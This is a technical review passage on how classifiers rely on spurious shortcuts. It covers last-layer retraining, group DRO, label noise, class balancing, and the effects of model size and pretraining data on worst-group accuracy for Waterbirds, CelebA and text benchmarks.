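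The probe's low scores do not necessarily mean that the frozen features lack information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% on Waterbirds by fitting the head to group-balanced data, using ImageNet features that had never been fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Ordinary training also does not always improve such features. *Freeze then Train* (2022) fitted balanced heads to the features before and after training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Training helped less as noise made the core feature less predictive of the label, and with enough noise it made the features worse on Waterbirds.

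## What fine-tuned features still contain

Kirichenko and colleagues used last-layer retraining to find out whether full fine-tuning damages the core feature or only leaves the head weighting it badly.

### Last-layer retraining, step by step

The procedure starts from a network that has gone through ordinary full fine-tuning on the unbalanced training set, without group labels. Last-layer retraining (DFR) then has five steps:

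1. Discard the head and freeze everything else.
2. Run a held-out set with group labels, usually the validation set, through the network and store the features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them per image. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset by keeping every example of the smallest group and picking equally many at random from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the subset.
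5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random subsets, and average the weights.

With features $z_i$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, and leaving out the constant term, step 4 minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i v^\top z_i}\right) + \tau \lVert v \rVert_1 .$$

The last term penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero. To choose its strength $\tau$, the researchers fit the head on half of the validation data, check worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refit on both halves.

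The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, so a balanced subset contains only 4 × 133 = 532 images, about a quarter of the number of features. With so few images, the details of the fit affect accuracy. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. On CelebA, a single fit gave about 85%, and averaging three fits gave 88.6%.

| Worst-group accuracy | Original head | New head | Group DRO |
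|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The first two columns differ only in the head. The new head lowers average accuracy (from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments) because the shortcut helps on data that resemble the training set.

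The new head also removes most of the sensitivity to training settings that makes ERM results hard to compare. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds with eight recipes. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% with the original heads and from 88.0% to 93.1% with new heads. The recipe that scored 24.1% used a strong weight penalty, and it still reached 88.0% with a new head.

### Waterbirds with the background removed

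In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the original head and changed the test images instead. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on the ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
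| 50% of backgrounds match the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background is removed, the network trained on a 100% match between bird and background recognizes the birds about as well as the one trained on balanced data. The first network was trained without any landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, and it misclassifies most of the worst group when the backgrounds are restored.

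Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests how the network can misclassify a bird in a full image but classify it correctly against grey. Suppose a duck contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird" even though the duck's own score is correct. If grey replaces the forest, the duck's +2 determines the answer and the network answers "waterbird".

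Errors on these images don't necessarily come from a shortcut learned in fine-tuning, as the last row of the table shows. A network trained only on grey backgrounds can't have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds, but it reaches only 75.2% on the ordinary images. Unfamiliar clutter alone may cause its errors, or the network may have learned some link between ducks and water from ImageNet.

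The pattern also held when the researchers reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. When bird and background matched in 95% of images, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%. It rose to 93.1% after the researchers removed the birds.

### Dominoes without pretraining

ImageNet contains many birds, so the Waterbirds networks may have kept bird features they learned in pretraining. To see what ordinary training learns without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights on their own version of the dominoes, whereas Trivedi and colleagues used a pretrained network. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. It shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

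After training, they fitted a logistic regression to the network's features on group-balanced data. At 95% and 99%, its worst-group accuracy almost equalled that of a network trained and tested with the top half blacked out. At 100%, the original head got 0% on the worst group in all three tasks because it used only the top digit. The logistic regression still did well on the 7s and 9s and on the clothes, but badly on cars and trucks.

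As a control, the researchers trained a network's features only to tell 0 from 1, then fitted a new head for the bottom half. This head reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. A high score from a new head therefore does not prove that training taught the core feature, since features learned from digits also distinguish coats from dresses well. At a 100% match, only the 7s and 9s scored clearly above the control, at about 99%. Cars and trucks stayed near 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

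So the network had hardly learned to tell cars from trucks. It started from random weights, so training had no such feature to destroy. Once the network can predict every label from the top digit, little error remains from which to learn the harder half.

Features lose information about the label gradually as the shortcut becomes more reliable. In another experiment, the label was one of five pairs of digits and the shortcut was the digit's colour. A small network trained with no correlation between colour and label reached 94.5%. When colour matched the label 95% of the time, the original head scored 40.8% and a new head scored 91.6%. At 99.5% the scores were 0% and 80.4%, and at 100% they were 0% and 77.3%.

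### Where group DRO gets its advantage

If group DRO's success came from better features, it should keep its lead over ERM when both networks get a new head. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison on four image datasets and two text datasets, but omitted group DRO on the chest X-ray dataset, which had no group labels for training.

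| Waterbirds, worst group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The lead of almost 22 points disappeared. On the other datasets, none of the methods that reweight groups or classes kept a lead of more than one or two points. If anything, the comparison favoured group DRO, because the researchers tuned it but not ERM.

Retraining the head didn't improve the best group DRO networks, except those for satellite images, where the validation and test photographs are newer than the training ones. The heads of the other networks were apparently close to the best possible already. Networks saved at the end of group DRO training usually had poor worst-group accuracy, and retraining the head fixed much of that. Continued training had evidently changed how the head weighted the features, but a new head could still use the core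 feature.

These results fit the rival explanation from the start of the report, that the head weights good features badly. If ERM had lost much of the core feature, fitting a linear head to a few hundred images couldn't have made its network match group DRO.

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted heads to predict the shortcut instead of the label. If full fine-tuning strengthened shortcuts inside the features, the shortcut should become easier to predict from them. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict in many of the networks, and on Waterbirds and the satellite images there was no consistent change. These results don't fully rule out strengthening, because a feature can become larger without becoming easier to predict, and a penalized head can use a large feature with small weights. Fine-tuning might therefore amplify the background and make the head more likely to rely on it, while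 a balanced head could still ignore it.

### Fine-tuned features against frozen ones

None of these results compares the fine-tuned features with the pretrained ones. ERM and group DRO could both have made the features worse by the same amount. If a new head reaches 91% on the core feature after fine-tuning, one fitted before fine-tuning might have reached 95%. Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted balanced heads to the pretrained ResNet-50.

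| Features under a new, balanced head | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining, no fine-tuning | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Training from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Full fine-tuning improved the features by 4.2 points on Waterbirds and 15.2 on CelebA, even though the training data contained the shortcut. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning does not destroy the core feature, at least on these two benchmarks. Izmailov and colleagues found nearly the same gain on Waterbirds for one network, from 88.2% to 92.9%, but almost no gain for many of the others. On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, every network they tried improved.

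Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning, because its 4,795 training images are too few to learn good features from scratch and ImageNet pretraining already provides most of the features the task needs. CelebA is a stronger test, because a network can learn nearly everything it needs about hair from its 162,770 photographs, and pretraining adds only about three points. A method that never updates the pretrained features would miss most of the gain from training on CelebA.

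The theorem on feature distortion applies when the training data lack whole directions, so networks fine-tuned without any minority images are the harder case. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training data before fine-tuning, worst-group accuracy with the original head fell to 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. They then fitted new heads to balanced subsets of the full training set (for Waterbirds, 224 images, 56 from each of the four groups) and reached 89.9% and 89.0%. Both figures are at least as high as those for the frozen features. This does not contradict Kumar and colleagues' results, which come from tests on new kinds of object or image.

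The researchers also fully fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-50 using only the small balanced validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Full fine-tuning does not produce a heavy reliance on the shortcut when the shortcut does not predict the label in the training data.

Retraining only the head has limits. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, while people go by shape. On test images whose texture and shape point to different classes, an ImageNet ResNet-50 predicted the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its head on a version of ImageNet with scrambled textures, which raised this to 34.0%. Training the entire network on those images gives 81.4%, so the features themselves were a large part of the problem.

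### When the labels are noisy

*Freeze then Train* describes a condition under which ordinary training does weaken the core feature. The condition depends on two kinds of noise. Core noise is the rate at which the recorded label disagrees with the core feature, for example because someone mistook a landbird for a waterbird. Spurious noise is the rate at which the shortcut disagrees with the recorded label. Standard Waterbirds has core noise of 0% and spurious noise of 5%. According to the paper's theorems, last-layer retraining works well when core noise is much smaller than spurious noise, and can fail when core noise is larger.

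A model with two numbers per example shows the reason. Let $x$ be the core feature, with variance 1. The label is $y = x + {}$noise of variance $\eta_c^2$, and in the training data the shortcut is $s = y + {}$noise of variance $\eta_s^2$. In the test data, $s$ is pure noise with the same variance $\eta_s^2$. The best prediction on the training data mixes the two:

$$\alpha x + (1-\alpha)s, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}.$$

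If the network can learn only one feature and learns this mixture, a new head can only multiply it by a constant, so increasing the weight on $x$ also increases the weight on the useless $s$. With $\eta_c^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta_s^2 = 0.4$, the mixture is 80% core feature. The best rescaling then adds an error of 0.024 to the unavoidable 0.1 from label noise, for a total of 1.24 times the minimum, which is within the theorem's bound of $1 + \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2 = 1.25$ times. If the two variances are swapped, the mixture is only 20% core feature and the added error is 0.62, well over half of the core feature's variance. A real network has many features and can keep the two partly separate, so the added error should be smaller.

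To test this, the researchers flipped up to 10% of the Waterbirds labels in both the fine-tuning data and the data for the new head, keeping spurious noise at 5%. The test labels were correct.

| Flipped labels | Frozen pretrained features | Full fine-tuning | *Freeze then Train* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

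All columns show worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. These figures aren't comparable with the other Waterbirds figures because the researchers used only two groups, one for each background. They reasoned that groups based on partly wrong labels would mean little.

The noise hardly affects the frozen features. Full fine-tuning starts 1.8 points ahead of them and ends 5.5 points behind, falling behind between 4% and 6% noise, about where the theory predicts the change. This is the best evidence so far that training on a shortcut can leave a pretrained network with worse features than it had. The cause is that the shortcut predicts the noisy labels better than the core feature does, rather than feature distortion.

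The same experiment gave a less clear result on CelebA. The researchers first discarded most of the non-blond women to reduce spurious noise to 6%. As core noise rose to 10%, fine-tuning's advantage over the frozen features shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but never became a disadvantage. The theory correctly predicted that the advantage would shrink, but wrongly predicted that it would reverse by the time core noise was well above spurious noise. On dominoes, with a pretrained ResNet-18 and both kinds of noise varied between 0% and 20%, the effect of fine-tuning ranged from a 6.7-point gain in accuracy to a 12-point loss.

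The proposed remedy keeps some of the pretrained features. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels, to the pretrained features of the training images, and freezes the resulting features as a quarter of the total. A second copy of the pretrained network learns the other three quarters through full fine-tuning, and last-layer retraining then fits a head to both parts. Compared with full fine-tuning alone, this raised accuracy by 4.8 points at 10% label noise, but it lowered accuracy by 0.5 points when the labels were clean and doubled the size of the network.

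This matters only when the shortcut predicts the recorded label better than the true class does. If annotators mislabel 1% of the images, the shortcut must match the recorded label more than 99% of the time, a much stronger correlation than in the usual benchmarks. If they mislabel 10%, a shortcut that matches 95% of the time is enough.

### How the two features develop during training

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tracked the core feature and the shortcut through training on artificial data, where they could set how hard each was to learn. In one experiment, each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of ten entries, which is the core feature. The shortcut is the product of four other entries and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. Products of more entries are much harder to learn, so a two-layer network with 100 hidden units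 learned the shortcut first and the core feature later.

The hidden units divided into two groups. Some kept their large weights on the shortcut's entries, and others gradually came to focus on the core entries. Last-layer retraining worked by reducing the weight on the first group relative to the second. Izmailov's and Kirichenko's results on images, and the finding that bird and background scores are additive, are what one would expect if something similar happens in larger networks.

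The shortcut also slows the core feature down, by an amount that one can calculate. Let $\lambda$ be the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. A network that has learned only the shortcut, and learned it as well as possible, gives the answer that the shortcut suggests a probability of $\lambda$. Its error is $1-\lambda$ on the majority examples and $\lambda$ on the minority. Weighted by how common each is, the total push towards the core feature is

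$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Without a shortcut, the initial error is ½ on every example. The network therefore learns the core feature at $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the normal initial speed. This factor is 19% at a match of 95%, 4% at 99% and zero at 100%, which is consistent with the failure on cars and trucks at 100% and the good results at 95% and 99% after long enough training. Qiu and colleagues found that, with an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the network eventually learned the core feature completely even at 99%. On small datasets, slower learning was associated with worse final results.

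The network retained the shortcut after learning the core feature. The shortcut's weights shrank over time when the match was around 60%, but they persisted when the match was high, even with regularization. A fine-tuned network therefore likely contains both features, however long it trains.

The calculation applies only partly to pretrained networks. Qiu and colleagues started from random weights and gave the two features separate entries of the input, whereas a bird and its reflection in the water are less cleanly separated. A pretrained network may also have the core feature from the start, in which case that feature's slow growth matters less.

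### How few balanced examples are enough

Qiu and colleagues saw the largest improvement from last-layer retraining when they used only a small amount of balanced data. A possible reason is that, in the same model, the best weight for a shortcut while the core feature is still weak is proportional to $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$. This logarithm is 4.6 when the shortcut matches the label in 99% of examples, 2.2 at 90%, 1.1 at 75% and 0 at 50%. A few minority examples are enough to lower the match from 99% to 90%, which removes about half of the weight.

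The examples used to fit the head should preferably be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the CelebA head to a balanced subset of the images used for fine-tuning, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they used validation images. With training images, it was 89.0% when the network had not already seen the minority group, blond men. A network probably produces different features for blond men it has memorized than for those it has not seen.

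In practice, it is often hard to find any minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared last-layer retraining and group DRO with newer methods under deliberately harsh conditions, with little data, a very strong shortcut, and a validation set as skewed as the training set. With so few minority examples, choosing settings by validation accuracy became unreliable. Methods that draw on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than last-layer retraining and group DRO. The most consistent of these methods adds copies of images to the training data, altered just enough to change the network's answer.

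Delzer and Bender also tried to work without known group labels. They computed heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision, then clustered the heatmaps to sort the images into groups. The method had trouble with complex features and very small groups.

The usual setup helps a lot on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 1,199 images, of which 133 are waterbirds on land. At the training set's proportions, there would be only 14. A balanced subset would shrink from 532 images to 56, and setting half of them aside to choose the penalty would leave seven waterbirds on land for measuring accuracy, so each one would change the group's measured accuracy by 14 percentage points. A disappointing result from last-layer retraining under such conditions is weak evidence about the features, because the new head may have had too few examples to learn to use the information about the bird that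 they contain.

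## Larger ImageNet and BERT models under full fine-tuning

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that larger models can do worse on minority groups when training gives every group the same total weight. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for their smallest network to more than 60% for large ones, even though average error fell.

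These results don't show what happens when a larger pretrained network is fully fine-tuned, because the CelebA networks started from random weights and the Waterbirds experiment fitted heads to frozen features. The weighting also required group labels, and with ERM, worst-group error was high at every size. Two later papers study pretrained networks, varying the network's size while keeping the pretraining data fixed.

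### Ordinary training at different sizes

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, fine-tuned several series of networks with ERM until training converged, using the same training settings for all sizes within a series. Their ResNets (18, 34, 101 and 152 layers) and VGG networks, an older design, differ in depth. Their versions of ResNet-18 and of MobileNet, a small network for devices such as phones, differ in width, the number of features each layer computes. The BERT models differ in both depth and width.

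The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, hair colour in CelebA, and a second CelebA task in which the label is lipstick and the shortcut is earrings. The table shows how worst-group error changes as the networks grow.

| Task | Pretrained, then fully fine-tuned | Trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Falls | Flat |
| MultiNLI | Falls | Flat |
| CelebA, hair colour | Flat | Flat |
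| CelebA, lipstick | Flat | Flat |

On Waterbirds, the pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error "approximately 18.39%" lower than the pretrained ResNet-18. Pham and colleagues don't specify whether that means percentage points or a relative reduction. Their only tabulated Waterbirds result for ERM is an error of 60.5%, for a network they don't name. From that starting point, the error would fall to 42.1% if they mean percentage points or 49.4% if they mean a relative reduction, a large improvement in either case.

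Only the pretrained networks improved with size, probably because a larger network learns better features from the same ImageNet photographs rather than because it has more capacity to fit Waterbirds. The flat results on CelebA hair colour fit this explanation. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared networks under balanced heads, pretraining added only about three points on CelebA, which leaves little room for better pretraining to help.

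One experiment trains only the last layer, repeating the Waterbirds set-up of Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper. A frozen ResNet-18 turns each image into features, a random matrix mixes these into $m$ new numbers, and logistic regression fits a head to them. "Size" here means $m$. The pretrained network is the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure how linear probing benefits from a larger one.

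The difference in training loss helps reconcile the two papers. Under ERM, worst-group error fell as $m$ grew and stayed around 50% once $m$ passed 1,000. Under the group-weighted loss, Sagawa and colleagues got an error of 26.6% with just 90 random features, and at best 42.4% with enough features to fit the training set perfectly. Larger models did worse in their experiment because the small ones had done fairly well. ERM gives poor results at any size, so a larger model has much less room to do worse.

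### Class balancing on CelebA and Waterbirds

Pham and colleagues did not balance the classes, so their CelebA data had 138,503 non-blond faces and 24,267 blond ones. LaBonte and colleagues compared the three usual forms of class balancing and added a fourth.

- *Subsetting* discards non-blond images at random until each class has 24,267.
- *Upsampling* draws each blond image 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one.
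- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on blond images by 5.7.
- *Mixture balancing* first discards non-blond images down to a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, and then upsamples the blond ones.

| CelebA training | Non-blond images kept | Draws of a blond image per draw of a non-blond one | Blond men as a share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 138,503 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Subsetting | 24,267 | 1 | 2.9% |
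| Mixture, 2:1 | 48,534 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Upsampling | 138,503 | 5.7 | 2.9% |

The three balanced methods in the table show the network the same mix of groups on average, and upweighting is equivalent to upsampling in expectation. Their results still differed. On CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets with the most uneven classes, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed as training went on and ended no better than without balancing.

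LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, which in CelebA is blond men. If each pass draws as many images as the training set contains, 20 passes of upsampling show the network each image of a blond man about 67 times and each image of a non-blond person about 12 times. Once the network has memorized the 1,387 images of blond men, training on them no longer helps it learn a general rule for hair color. Stopping training early at the right time seems to prevent much of the damage, but finding that time may require group labels.

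The 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues offers a reason why discarding images works differently from reweighting them. They analyse a linear model with so many noise features that it can memorize any training example. One way to fit the data perfectly is to use the shortcut and memorize the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. The other is to use the core feature. In their model the core feature is noisy, so this second solution has to memorize a fixed fraction of all $n$ examples. With $\sigma^2$ as the size of the noise and $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ as constants, the squared sizes of the weights satisfy

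$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

Training favours small weights, so the model learns the shortcut when $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than $n$. Counting a minority example six times changes neither bound, because the model has to memorize it only once. Discarding majority examples lowers $n$, which lets the model use the core feature with smaller weights. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to 1,387 images, leaving 3.4% of the data, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Reweighting the full dataset gave 25.6% at best.

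Their version balances groups, but the same count gives a rough idea of when subsetting the classes should help. On CelebA, subsetting reduces $n$ from 162,770 to 48,534 and keeps all the blond men. On Waterbirds, it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 and the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. The two minority groups together remain 5% of the training set, so the shortcut is just as reliable, and the network has less than half the data. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, subsetting did raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA and lower it on Waterbirds. They explain the Waterbirds result by the smaller share of landbirds on water, which drops from 3.8% to 2.5%.

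With the largest ConvNeXt-V2 and BERT models, mixture balancing gave the highest worst-group accuracy on two of the three datasets, reaching 81.1% on Waterbirds with a 2:1 mixture and 77.6% on CivilComments with a 3:1 mixture. Plain subsetting was best on CelebA, at 74.1%. The researchers chose the mixture ratio by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, but choosing by the lowest accuracy over classes would have led to the same ratio every time.

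### Model size with and without balancing

To see how balancing interacts with model size, LaBonte and colleagues fully fine-tuned six ConvNeXt-V2 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA and five BERT models on CivilComments and MultiNLI. The models have between 3.4 million and 109 million weights. They ran every setting three times and did not stop training early, so that they could see the full effect of overfitting. On CelebA, this meant about three times as many training steps as usual.

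They also marked the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which a model first classifies every training example correctly. In the 2020 experiments, models too small to reach this threshold had the lowest worst-group error.

With suitable class balancing, worst-group accuracy rose with model size, by up to 12 points among models that fitted the training set perfectly and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, it stayed flat or fell as models grew. The largest declines were on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in all cases.

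Worst-group accuracy kept improving well beyond the threshold on Waterbirds and CelebA, contrary to the pattern from 2020, but fell slightly on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, larger BERT models had much higher worst-group accuracy, but none reached the threshold.

LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in Waterbirds and CelebA may be less informative, relative to the core feature, than in settings where larger models do worse. This agrees with simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, in which larger models did worse only if the majority groups were large enough and the shortcut was informative enough. With equal groups, larger models did better. Pretraining may have a similar effect by making the core feature less noisy, since a network that already recognises birds has fewer exceptions to memorise. Neither paper tests this directly.

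The 40-point figure is hard to interpret because the smallest BERT has only 4.4 million weights, and a model that small may do poorly on the worst group mainly because it does poorly at the task overall. A larger model can then gain many points without relying any less on negation words or identity terms. Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't distinguish better overall performance from less reliance on these words, so the robustness gap would be more informative.

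Pham and colleagues had earlier seen clear gains from size on Waterbirds without balancing, but the ConvNeXt-V2 networks trained without balancing gained nothing from size or got worse. The two papers used different architectures, optimizers (SGD with momentum in one, AdamW in the other), batch sizes and learning rates. Such settings strongly affect worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so larger models probably help unbalanced training under some recipes and not others.

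LaBonte and colleagues found that, even after class balancing, the minority group's features within a class usually spread more widely along their direction of greatest variance than the majority group's do. In 9 of 12 fine-tuning runs, the class with the largest imbalance in spread also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups, compared with 5.5 runs expected by chance. But the 12 runs cover only four datasets, with three runs each, and a correlation can't establish that the spread causes the errors.

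### Size crossed with adaptation method

An experiment by LaBonte and colleagues provides direct evidence on whether full fine-tuning loses the benefits of scale. They adapted five pretrained ResNets, from ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights) to ResNet-152 (58.1 million), to Waterbirds and CelebA. For each model, they compared training only the last layer with training the whole network, both with and without class balancing.

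| Dataset | Effect of balancing on the level | Effect of balancing on the trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Varies with size | Much more favourable, under both methods |
| CelebA | Much higher | Little or none |

Full fine-tuning does not explain why larger models fail to help on Waterbirds. Even when only the last layer was trained, the trend with model size was much better after balancing the classes. Last-layer training cannot distort the features, so something other than distortion must hold back the unbalanced models in that case. The balanced models also improved with size under full fine-tuning.

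Balancing may help under both methods partly because it removes a constant shift toward the larger class. In logistic regression, having 3.31 times as many landbirds as waterbirds adds about $\log 3.31 = 1.2$ to the "landbird" score of every image. For a waterbird on land, this pushes the score in the same wrong direction as the background does. A waterbird misclassified by a margin of 1 would be classified correctly after balancing. In CelebA the corresponding shift is $\log 5.71 = 1.7$, and it works against blond men. However, a constant shift would explain a higher level of worst-group accuracy more easily than a steeper slope, so it can't fully explain the effect of balancing on Waterbirds.

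On CelebA, worst-group accuracy showed no clear trend with model size, so the results can't show whether the adaptation method affects that trend. The lack of a clear trend might be specific to ResNets. ConvNeXt-V2 networks pretrained on the same images improved more with size on CelebA under full fine-tuning with suitable balancing.

This comparison is good evidence that class balance affects scaling under both methods, because each balanced series has an unbalanced counterpart trained with the same method. It is weaker evidence about how the methods differ. The researchers trained the last layer with SGD for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.001, and the whole network with AdamW at 0.00001, for 100 passes on Waterbirds. A difference in accuracy between the methods could therefore come from the optimizer or from a last layer that hadn't finished training. A favourable trend under both methods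 also doesn't rule out a steeper slope under one of them.

Differences in output width also complicate comparisons between ResNets under last-layer training. ResNet-50 has only 10% more weights than ResNet-34, but it outputs 2,048 features instead of 512, so the head gets four times as many inputs. A change in the head's accuracy between the two may therefore have more to do with output width than with network size.

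The experiment does not include LP-FT or LoRA, so it can't compare methods that change the features a little with those that change them a lot. Its largest network is also small by current standards, and all of its training sets contain some minority images. LaBonte and colleagues warn that their results would probably not carry over to data where the shortcut always matches the label, which is where the distortion theorem is most relevant.

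### Later evidence

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether a new head could repair the collapse under upsampling and upweighting, using a ResNet-50 and the largest of the BERT models. On CelebA, full fine-tuning with upweighting did very badly. When they froze that network and fitted a new head to class-balanced data from the validation set, worst-group accuracy recovered to within one standard deviation of the best result from full fine-tuning with any kind of class balancing. The features evidently still contained the information needed for classification, and most of the collapse was in the head.

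In a second experiment, Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the data that trained the whole network and the held-out data that trained the new head, while keeping the amount of data at each stage constant. The new head clearly beat ordinary training only when its data had the better group balance, and it did worse when its data had the worse balance. Its accuracy at a given ratio was close to that of an entire network trained at the same ratio, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. They found little sign that retraining the head had an advantage of its own, as they had first suspected it might.

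This supports the view that the balance of the data matters more than which weights are updated, at least once the network has been fine-tuned. However, the experiment uses only one model size per kind of data, so it can't confirm the interaction between size and balance. The 2026 papers that do vary size don't repeat the full comparison of adaptation methods.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared ResNet-18, 34, 50 and 101 on seven fairness datasets. Larger networks were slightly better overall, but not consistently for the worst group. The paper recommends choosing a moderate size and focusing on tuning the optimization settings instead. These findings are similar to the ResNet results on CelebA and are another reason not to generalize from Waterbirds.

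On Waterbirds, the upward trend extends to much larger networks. *$A^2$* (2026) reports results for DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels. Worst-group accuracy was 72.7% with 21 million weights, 84.0% with 86 million, 89.3% with 300 million and 92.8% with 1.1 billion. Some of this gain may come from how finely the network divides up the image. When the researchers enlarged the images from 224 to 518 pixels a side, the smallest network rose to 81.6% and the 300-million one only to 90.3%, which roughly halved the gap between them. These comparisons don't measure the effect of full fine-tuning.

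Balancing may also matter more as language models grow. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), group balancing had little effect on a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights, but its relative advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grew steadily up to 9 billion. This resembles the interaction in the ConvNeXt-V2 and BERT experiments, at nearly a hundred times the size. The resemblance is only suggestive, because groups of examples from different areas of knowledge need not involve a shortcut.

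*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample. It evaluated 194 models that learn from images paired with text. When only model size varied, larger models gained an average of 2.6% on ImageNet but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a dataset of car images with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Across all the models, the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than network size did.

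## More pretraining data for vision models

Most of the experiments on network size kept the pretraining photographs the same. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) varied the photographs too. Ghosal, Ming and Li took vision transformers and ResNets pretrained on either ImageNet-1k (1.3 million photographs) or ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) and fully fine-tuned them on Waterbirds.

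### Full fine-tuning after 1.3 or 12.8 million photographs

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 5.6 million weights | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| ResNet, 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet, 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| ResNet, 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

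More pretraining data helped all six networks. The largest network of each kind did worse than the middle one when pretrained on ImageNet-1k, but with ImageNet-21k, performance improved with each increase in size.

The comparison is cleaner for the ResNets, because the two sets of transformers also differ in data augmentation (random alteration of images during pretraining). Even for the ResNets, the content of the extra photographs may matter as much as their number. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the larger ImageNet, which they call ImageNet-22k, includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes.

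The gains were much smaller on CelebA, where Ghosal and colleagues used grey hair as the label instead of blond hair. Men make up 80% of the grey-haired training images. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.0 points for the largest transformer and 4.4 for the middle one, but fell by 1.1 for the smallest. For the ResNets, the changes were +1.5, −0.4 and −3.2 points, from largest to smallest. Ghosal and colleagues describe the improvement for ResNets as marginal, but accuracy fell for two of the three.

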